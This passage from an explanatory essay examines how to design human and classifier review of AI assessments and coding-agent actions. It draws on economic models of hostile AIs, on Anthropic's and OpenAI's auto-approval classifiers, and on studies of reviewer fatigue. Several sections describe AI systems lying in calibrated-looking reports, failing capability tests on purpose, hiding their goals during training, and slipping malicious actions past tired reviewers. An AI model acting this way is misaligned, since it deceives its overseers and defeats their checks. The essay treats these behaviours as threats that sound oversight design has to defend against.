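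This is the best policy in the example, and it has the one-sided form that Xu derives in general. When the most informative rule isn't optimal, the designer should usually keep one message as strong as the AI can make it and weaken the other. Here the high message still means 0.9, but the low one means 0.5 instead of 0.4, because at 0.4 the reviewer would ignore her own good findings.

The earlier argument that a Bayesian reviewer has a convex V assumed that she wanted as many correct decisions as possible. This reviewer has a different goal, and her V falls to 60 per cent at 0.4 and jumps to 80 per cent at 0.5. So V can fail to be convex even if the reviewer reasons perfectly and never skimps on effort.

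Changing her incentives would work better than hiding the score. If she considered both mistakes equally bad, perhaps because the shop made her share the liability for needless blocks, she would follow her check on the 60 actions rated 0.4 and get 48 right. With full disclosure and the software running the 40 actions rated 0.9, 84 of the 100 decisions would be right.

### Requiring a human decision or maximal accuracy

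Under the second policy in the table, a person makes every decision and gets the most accurate information available. This policy does worse than the software alone and worse than the reviewer without the AI's scores. Xu shows that each of the policy's two rules can backfire in this way for some cases whenever the two cutoffs differ and none of the reviewer's findings is conclusive.

Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a requirement to delegate every case. This reading is stricter than the article's wording, since a person can oversee a system without deciding each case. The result applies more clearly to a company that chooses to adopt such a rule.

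Xu also suggests that conflicting goals may explain why people who use algorithms often do worse than expected, for example when clinicians choose antidepressants, but the paper doesn't test this. Conflicting goals can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checkers had no such conflict and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. But conflicting goals could easily matter for an employee who fears a reprimand.

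### Using the model in the shop

Even when software applies the message rule, a manager might be tempted to break the commitment, because the exact scores remain in the logs. The logs would show that 15 of the actions awaiting review are rated 0.9, and the manager might tell the software to run those without review, since the software would be right about them more often than the reviewer. The 60 remaining actions would then have a disclosed probability of 0.4. Once the reviewer understood the change, she would block them all, and the total would fall from 82.5 to 72. This temptation doesn't arise in Xu's model, because the designer sees only the message.

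The assumption that the designer knows the reviewer's goals is shakier. If her true cutoff is 0.85 instead of 0.8, a good finding no longer persuades her when her confidence starts at 0.5. She blocks all 75 actions in the pool, and the total number of correct decisions drops to 60, well below full automation. Giving all 100 actions the same message is safer, because a good finding then raises her confidence to 0.857 and she still gets 80 right.

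Xu notes that a reviewer's goals are hard to separate from her private information using data on her decisions. A designer who measures V doesn't have to separate them, but the measurement would need to be very precise near the jump. V could also change whenever the shop reprimanded someone.

The model also treats each case separately, while agents act in sequences. If the reviewer blocks a refund, the agent may propose a smaller one or send the customer a voucher instead, so her incentive to block depends on what she expects the agent to try next.

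### An AI whose goals are unknown

So far we have assumed that the AI reports its assessment honestly. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether the AI is trying to help or to do harm.

Their example is a risky treatment that works for 40 of every 100 patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without more information, the designer treats nobody. The designer then lets the AI use a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how many in each group need treatment. Suppose the attribute is perfectly informative and the AI lies:

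| Group | Patients | Patients who need treatment | Number the AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The report matches the only facts the designer can check, the size of each group and the total number of patients who need treatment. It implies that two thirds of group B need treatment, so the designer treats all 60 patients in that group, and none of them benefits. The payoff per patient is −0.6, compared with 0.4 if the report had been honest.

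More historical data would restrict the lie but not prevent it. For example, if the designer also knew the success rate in each age group, the AI's report would have to match all of those rates, but it could still be false about the new attribute within each group.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

The designer can't make the AI honest, but can limit how many patients its report affects by choosing which attributes it can use. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients need treatment and the designer is willing to risk treating 10 wrongly. The designer should then let the AI use only an attribute that singles out at most 10 patients. An honest AI can use it to get those patients treated if they need it, and a hostile one can get at most 10 treated wrongly. The hostile AI can't get the other 90 treated, because at least 45 of them would have to need treatment, and the designer knows that only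 30 of the 100 do.

When the share who need treatment is between one third and two thirds, a hostile AI has more room to lie, as it did with group B. For a share of 40 per cent, the designer has three main options:

| Attribute the AI may use | Payoff if the AI helps | Payoff if it does harm | Best if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that separates 40 per cent from 60 per cent | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
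| One that singles out just under 20 per cent | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option halves the possible gain but cuts the possible loss by two thirds. The limit is just under 20 per cent because the AI could otherwise get the larger group treated by claiming that half of it needed treatment.

When there are several groups of patients, the designer should withdraw trust gradually as the chance of a hostile AI rises, starting with the groups in the middle range whose success rates are furthest from one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another need treatment. The designer first limits the AI to influencing 30 per cent of patients in the 65 per cent group. Doing the same in the other group would give up more of the AI's help, because it could then influence only 4 per cent of those patients.

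Designers may also know how informative an attribute could be. For example, a certain heart rhythm might prove that a patient needs treatment, even though none can rule it out. With such an attribute, an honest AI can do more good than a hostile AI can do harm. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment, it can then be worth relying on the AI to some extent until the chance that it is hostile reaches about 71 per cent, rather than 50 per cent.

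Fudenberg and Liang consider only AIs that are fully aligned or fully hostile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for degrees of misalignment and reaches a compatible conclusion. It is rational to hand every decision to an AI only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned, but it can be rational to hand particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI if it is accurate enough or can do things that people can't.

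### How much protection calibration gives

A proper test of calibration would expose the AI's lie about groups A and B, because group B has a score of two thirds but none of its patients need treatment. If the score were right, the chance that none of ten randomly sampled patients from group B needed treatment would be about 1 in 59,000. The lie succeeds because the designer has no outcomes for the new groups and can check only totals. A shop that compares its agent's average score with the overall share of acceptable actions relies on the same weak check.

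Testing calibration on past outcomes helps only if the AI behaves the same way afterwards. A hostile AI that could recognise an audit might give honest scores during it and misleading scores at other times. The shop should therefore check a random sample of live cases that the AI can't predict, including automated ones.

But even an AI whose scores always match the frequencies can pursue its own goals. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that sees a series of yes-or-no facts and wants a person to answer "yes" as often as possible, while the person wants to be right. The AI commits to a rule for its messages and the person knows the rule, as in the example of the prosecutor and the judge.

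Suppose the shop's agent has the goal of getting as many of its actions run as possible. It makes 100 unrelated proposals, each with a 40 per cent chance of being acceptable, and the reviewer has no information of her own. Without the agent's messages, she would block them all and be right about 60. The agent's best rule is to recommend all 40 acceptable actions and 40 of the 60 unacceptable ones. Half of the recommended actions are acceptable, so she is willing to run all 80. She is right about 40 of those and about the 20 she blocks, so her total is still 60. The messages are perfectly calibrated, with a 50 per cent chance that a recommended action is acceptable and no chance that any other is, but they benefit only the agent, which gets 80 actions run instead of none.

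If the cases are related, the AI's best rule may help her too. Yachbes and Tardos prove that someone who would get R of n answers right without the AI gets at most (n + R)/2 right with it. This limit is 80 in the example and never more than 1.5 times R. In their best example, which has six related facts, the person does about 26 per cent better than without the AI.

Recalibration can stop an AI from misstating its average accuracy, but the AI can still choose which cases get the same score. That choice matters when some mistakes are much worse than others. An agent could give a score of 0.95 to 19 harmless refunds and to the deletion of the customer database. The scores would be calibrated, because 19 of the 20 actions are harmless, but software that ran everything above 0.9 would delete the database. A designer who doubts the AI's goals should therefore limit automation by how much damage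 an action can do, as well as by its score.

### From predictions to agent actions

Parts of Fudenberg and Liang's model fit the shop well. Blocking an action is usually a fairly safe default, like leaving a patient untreated. Restricting what an agent knows is harder, because it needs access to files to do its work, but the designer can limit how often its assessment changes a decision. For a type of action that the software normally blocks, a quota could allow at most 10 per cent of the agent's proposals through without review on the basis of its score.

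The payoffs fit less well, because the loss from a harmful action can be far larger than the gain from a good one. If it is nine times as large, a quota of 10 per cent risks a loss of 0.9 per proposal for a possible gain of 0.1. When few proposals are acceptable, relying on the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is hostile is below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the gain and loss are equal. A shop rarely has a precise estimate of this chance or of the loss from an untried action.

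The assumption of a one-time decision clearly fails because the shop makes repeated decisions. It can learn from outcomes, but a hostile agent could also behave well for months while waiting for a valuable opportunity. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated interaction to future work, but point to a related model in which the designer mixes tests with real tasks and an AI with imperfect memory can't tell them apart. In that model, with enough tests, hostile AIs either make a revealing mistake or behave well to avoid detection.

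The designer can also retrain an agent after seeing what it does. AISI notes that economists usually treat a sender's goals as fixed, whereas training can change an AI's goals. An AI that understands this may hide its goals to keep them from being changed, so its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of what it will do later.

The UK AI Security Institute also funds research on these problems. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists a grant for work on mechanism and information design by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues. An early result is a preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which includes a model of a designer who tests an AI's capabilities before deciding what it may do. An AI can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its capabilities.

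Suppose the shop wants to let a weak agent issue refunds of up to £200 but a more capable one only up to £50, because it expects the capable agent's goals to differ more from its own. The capable agent can then fail a capability test on purpose to get the higher limit. Bergemann and colleagues show that when more capable AIs have goals that differ more from the designer's, the designer can do no better than set one limit for all of them, so testing adds nothing. When more capable AIs have goals that differ less, the designer can give higher limits to those that pass, and does as well as someone who knew their capabilities and goals. The model covers limits on an agent's actions, not human review, but the shop can apply its main condition directly by never giving an agent a looser limit for doing worse on a test.

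## Reviewing a stream of agent actions with limited attention

A shop's agent may propose hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. The theory so far has treated each case separately, as if the reviewer had seen no others. In a long stream of cases, her accuracy also depends on how many she has to review and how rare the harmful ones are.

Suppose that 10 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions are harmful. The AI assessments are useful but imperfect, so the 50 most suspect actions contain 6 of the harmful ones, and the 200 most suspect contain 9. Reviewers become less careful as their workload grows:

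| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Share of those caught (%) | Harmful actions stopped | Reviews per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 90 | 5.4 | 9 |
| 200 | 9 | 70 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 333 |

Reviewing 200 actions stops the most harm, and reviewing all 1,000 stops the least. When the number of reviews rises from 50 to 200, reviewers see 3 more harmful actions and catch 70 per cent of them, or 2.1. They also become less careful, so they catch 1.2 fewer of the 6 they would have seen anyway. When the number rises from 200 to 1,000, they see only one more harmful action, which adds 0.3 to the number caught, and they catch 3.6 fewer of the other 9.

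Extra reviews catch more harmful actions only if the number of harmful actions that reviewers see grows by a larger factor than the share they catch shrinks. Going from 50 to 200 reviews meets this condition, because the number seen grows by a factor of 1.5 and the share caught shrinks by a factor of about 1.3. Going from 200 to 1,000 reduces the number caught, because the factors are 1.1 and 2.3.

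A designer who works out the best policy from V misses this effect because the calculation assumes that V stays the same when the policy changes. Here, sending one more refund to review also affects all the others. If the shop had measured its reviewers while they handled 50 actions a day, it would expect them to stop 9 harmful actions when they review all 1,000, but they would stop only 3.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 99 per cent of the time. Most organisations would prefer a reviewer who catches 3 of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 20 good ones, but she is right only 97.3 per cent of the time. The designer therefore has to weight missed harmful actions and wrongly blocked good ones by how much damage each does.

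Reviewers might miss more harmful actions because they are tired, or because they have seen so many harmless ones that they no longer expect anything else. Hiring more reviewers could help only with tiredness, because it gives each reviewer less to do but doesn't change the share of actions that are harmful.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this problem for a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands. Turan collected 125 possible actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a threshold went to a reviewer.

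For a reviewer who never tires, the best policy was to send her almost every action. Turan had treated running an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the risk scores were too weak to identify a group of actions that could safely run without review.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer is perfectly reliable for her first C reviews and gets steadily worse after that. At her ℓth review, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

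max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half by the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. The table shows the results for three values of C. "Dangerous" actions include those that need approval as well as those that should be blocked.

| Reviews before she tires (C) | Share of actions reviewed under the safest policy (%) | Dangerous actions that get through under that policy (%) | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything (%) |
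|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 56 | 69 |
| 25 | 64 | 42 | 57 |
| 50 | 72 | 22 | 39 |

In every case, reviewing about two thirds of the actions is safer than reviewing all of them. But no real reviewer took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. That share also depends on the test set, in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. The safest share to review is probably far lower when one action in a hundred is harmful.

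Turan used the same curve to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If C is 25 and the software sends 88 per cent of harmless actions to review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, and the reviewer then misses the malicious action about 40 per cent of the time. If the software sends only 26 per cent to review, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80 per cent of the time under either policy. Sending fewer harmless actions to review therefore means the attacker needs more of them, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

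### Disagreement about which actions are risky

V also requires a correct answer for every case, and people may disagree about the answer. Some employees would let an agent install a software package without asking, while others would want to review the request first.

Turan had three versions of a language model label the 125 actions, one told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Fleiss' kappa extends the kappa used for the fact-checking labels to more than two people:

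κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often two labellers agree on average and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If three labels are equally common, Pₑ is one third, and a kappa of 0.52 means that two labellers agree on about 68 per cent of actions.

The cautious version called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic version called 87 safe. An AI calibrated to the cautious version would rate the actions 0.36 on average, and one calibrated to the pragmatic version would rate them 0.70. So a shop must decide whose standard to use before it can calibrate the assessments or measure V. We don't know how much real employees would disagree, because Turan instructed the three versions to have different attitudes to risk.

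### Real reviewers and planted commands

The best evidence from real people comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running most commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use it in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

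Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This drop is equally consistent with fatigue and with the effect of rarity. Each session contained only one planted command, so a tester who reached it late had done more reviews and had also seen a longer run of harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether the planted command's timing was random, so people who click quickly may also be overrepresented among the late cases.

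The testers added very little to the classifier. Of the 116 commands it allowed, they refused 6. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But these testers had to review every request the agent made. The experiment doesn't show whether they would catch more of the classifier's mistakes if they saw only a handful of requests a day.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't risking their own files, and the experiment didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

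Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were acceptable. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a user might reject a plan simply because she wants a different design.

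### How agent products decide what runs without approval

Since August 2026, Claude Code has used this classifier by default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the software sorts actions:

- It runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and specific kinds of command that the user has allowed in advance.
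- It also runs edits to files inside the project, which the user can check and undo later.
- It sends everything else to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions that the quick check would block.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

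On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite that work's history.

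At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, the classifier would block 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones. About one in six blocked actions would then be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole stream. Reviewers who saw only the blocked actions would have fewer than 500 cases to read and a good reason to read them carefully, but they would never see the 17 harmful actions that the classifier allowed.

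OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. A second model decides about actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

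| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action stayed in the sandbox and ran | 9,280 |
| The second model approved it | 713 |
| The second model refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The second model refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

In manual mode, the user would have had to decide 720 times instead of 3. On mostly artificial test cases, the second model refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3 per cent of those in which instructions hidden in a file or web page had taken control of the agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and AI systems trying to break the check sometimes got it to approve harmful actions. They also say the check doesn't defend against an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation,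 *Auto-review*, the feature changes who approves an action but doesn't give the agent new permissions.

Both products sort actions largely by what they could damage, and do so before any model judges how risky the actions are. A designer who doubts the AI's goals should do the same. Neither company describes showing the user a probability that an action is acceptable, so the products' error rates can help a designer decide which actions humans review, but not whether to use full disclosure or pooling.

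### How people treat permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third had become less careful over time.

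About 77 per cent of them also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Such selective checking could be a good use of limited time, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most commands of the kind that should have made them stop. People may overestimate how careful they are, or they may be more careful on their own computers than in a paid study.

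Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that almost half of active users have written rules that allow some commands automatically. Most of those rules cover a whole programming language, which lets the agent do nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. In the theory, the designer decides which cases reach the reviewer, but here the reviewer can change that policy, so a designer who sends her too many cases may end up with no review at all.

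Asking users to write better rules in advance may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than either having them review each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved most of the actions that overstepped the task.

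Careless approvals can also spoil a shop's calibration data. If reviewers see all 1,000 actions in the invented example and stop 3 of the 10 harmful ones, the other 7 go into the records as approved. A shop that treats approval as proof that an action was acceptable would train or recalibrate its AI to rate such actions highly. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of habit or time pressure.

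### Checking part of an assessment

A reviewer can also save attention within a single case by checking only some parts of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts to choose. An AI rates every aspect of a case, a person rates a few of them, and a statistical model combines all the ratings into a prediction. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

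(weight of the aspect in the final decision)² × (variance in people's ratings that the AI's ratings don't explain).

In this invented example for a refund, the reviewer has time to check one aspect:

| Aspect | Weight | Unexplained variance | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record | 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Customer's explanation | 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Tone of the customer's message | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

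The delivery record matters most to the decision, but the AI already reads it almost as a person would. The AI is worst at judging tone, which hardly affects the decision. So the reviewer should check the customer's explanation. A large gap between the AI's ratings and people's ratings isn't enough to justify asking a reviewer, because if the AI always rates explanations 0.2 too low, the software can add 0.2.

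Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and predicted the average score, from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the paper. With human ratings for only three aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. Rules that picked the most important aspects, or those on which the AI and people disagreed most, did substantially worse.

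A language model extracted the human ratings from finished reviews, however, and those reviewers had considered everything, so nobody reviewed only three aspects of a paper. This probably makes the ratings fit the final scores too well, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper, so the experiment supports a fixed checklist more than choosing aspects case by case. And because a statistical model made the predictions, the results don't show how people would respond to the AI's ratings of the other seven aspects.

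### What to show a busy reviewer

When a reviewer has a stream of cases to check, seeing the AI's scores can help her divide her time, a benefit that disclosure lacks in a single case. Suppose she has to review the 200 most suspect actions from the first example, 9 of which are harmful. Without scores, she gives them equal attention, catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones and stops 6.3. With scores, she might spend most of her time on the 50 most suspect, catching 90 per cent of the 6 harmful actions there and 40 per cent of the 3 among the rest, for a total of 6.6. The gain among the top 50 outweighs the loss among the other 150. But if she stops reading those 150 entirely, the total falls to 5.4. The fact-checking experiment can't show which effect is larger, since each person judged no more than about 40 statements.

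Software can also replace the record of what an agent did with a short account of what an action would change. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a sandbox produces a report of a command's effects before an approving model decides. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The report showed that the tool would also overwrite the project's source code. In another case, a command to update a database would have deleted three tables. These cases show how the reports can help, but not how often auto mode makes such mistakes.

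Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. When Anthropic included these, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped its task, perhaps because the agent's arguments influenced it. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

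This resembles the experiment at Google DeepMind, where people did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict. A designer might therefore show reviewers the likely effects of an action and leave out the agent's argument for it. This recommendation is tentative because the tests on agent actions used models rather than people as approvers, and the DeepMind raters were checking sentences.

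Reviewers of long runs must also find the decisions that deserve attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes shortcuts that developers said they use, such as treating code that passes its tests as correct. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, but the shortcut is easy to understand when an agent has changed dozens of files.

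*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how that shortcut can fail. The researchers made 500 software changes that altered documented behaviour but passed all the existing tests. For example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers began to accept similar ones. They asked eight language models to find the changes and the evidence for them. In other tasks, the models had to find behaviour that the instructions left open, or decisions in real coding sessions that the user later objected to.

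Sun and colleagues also organised the evidence by linking each agent action to the request behind it and its result. This improved the models' scores in most tests, but the models remained far from reliable. On 100 real sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, with or without the organised evidence. Even those scores may overstate the models' performance, because the test on real sessions counts only decisions that users noticed and complained about.

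More detail wouldn't necessarily help people either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42 per cent said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or the amount of text, yet 58 per cent wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done. A system could meet both needs by keeping the record for investigating problems and normally showing the reviewer a short report. These studies didn't test whether such reports help people catch more harmful actions.

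### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practice and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who constantly approve requests stop paying attention to them.

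In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that a mostly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. If so, improving the agent could lower the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch, even if their workload stays the same.

The opposing view is that reviewers fail because they face too many pointless decisions and would do better with fewer, well-chosen ones. Turan's simulation supports this only because it is built on that assumption. Anthropic's experiment partly supports it, since testers caught very little when they had to approve everything, but nobody tested whether the same people do better when a classifier removes the routine requests.

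The disagreement is partly about timescales. Fewer reviews should reduce fatigue, which builds up over hours, but could worsen the loss of skill and familiarity with the work, which happens over months. In the invented example, a reviewer who sees 50 actions a day catches 90 per cent of the 6 harmful ones. Reviewing 50 would stop less harm than reviewing all 1,000 only if her catch rate fell below 50 per cent. Such a large loss of skill seems unlikely to happen quickly, but the evidence is thin, and some of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

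Neither side wants people to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate interruptions at important points, rotation between tasks, training, and work that maintains people's skills. Passi and Singh also want interruptions only where they matter, and they want users to have the knowledge and authority to act on what they find. These proposals are compatible with sending fewer cases to review, and mainly add that the designer has to consider what reviewers do with the rest of their day. An employee who still handles some refunds from start to finish will probably notice more when she checks the refunds an agent handled.

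A shop could also check whether its reviewers are getting worse at catching harmful actions by planting harmful-looking requests that can't run, as Anthropic's vendor did. Adding five a day to the 50 most suspect actions would raise the reviewer's workload by a tenth and the share of harmful-looking cases from 12 to 20 per cent. That might make her more alert, and her catch rate would then overstate how well she does on days without planted cases.
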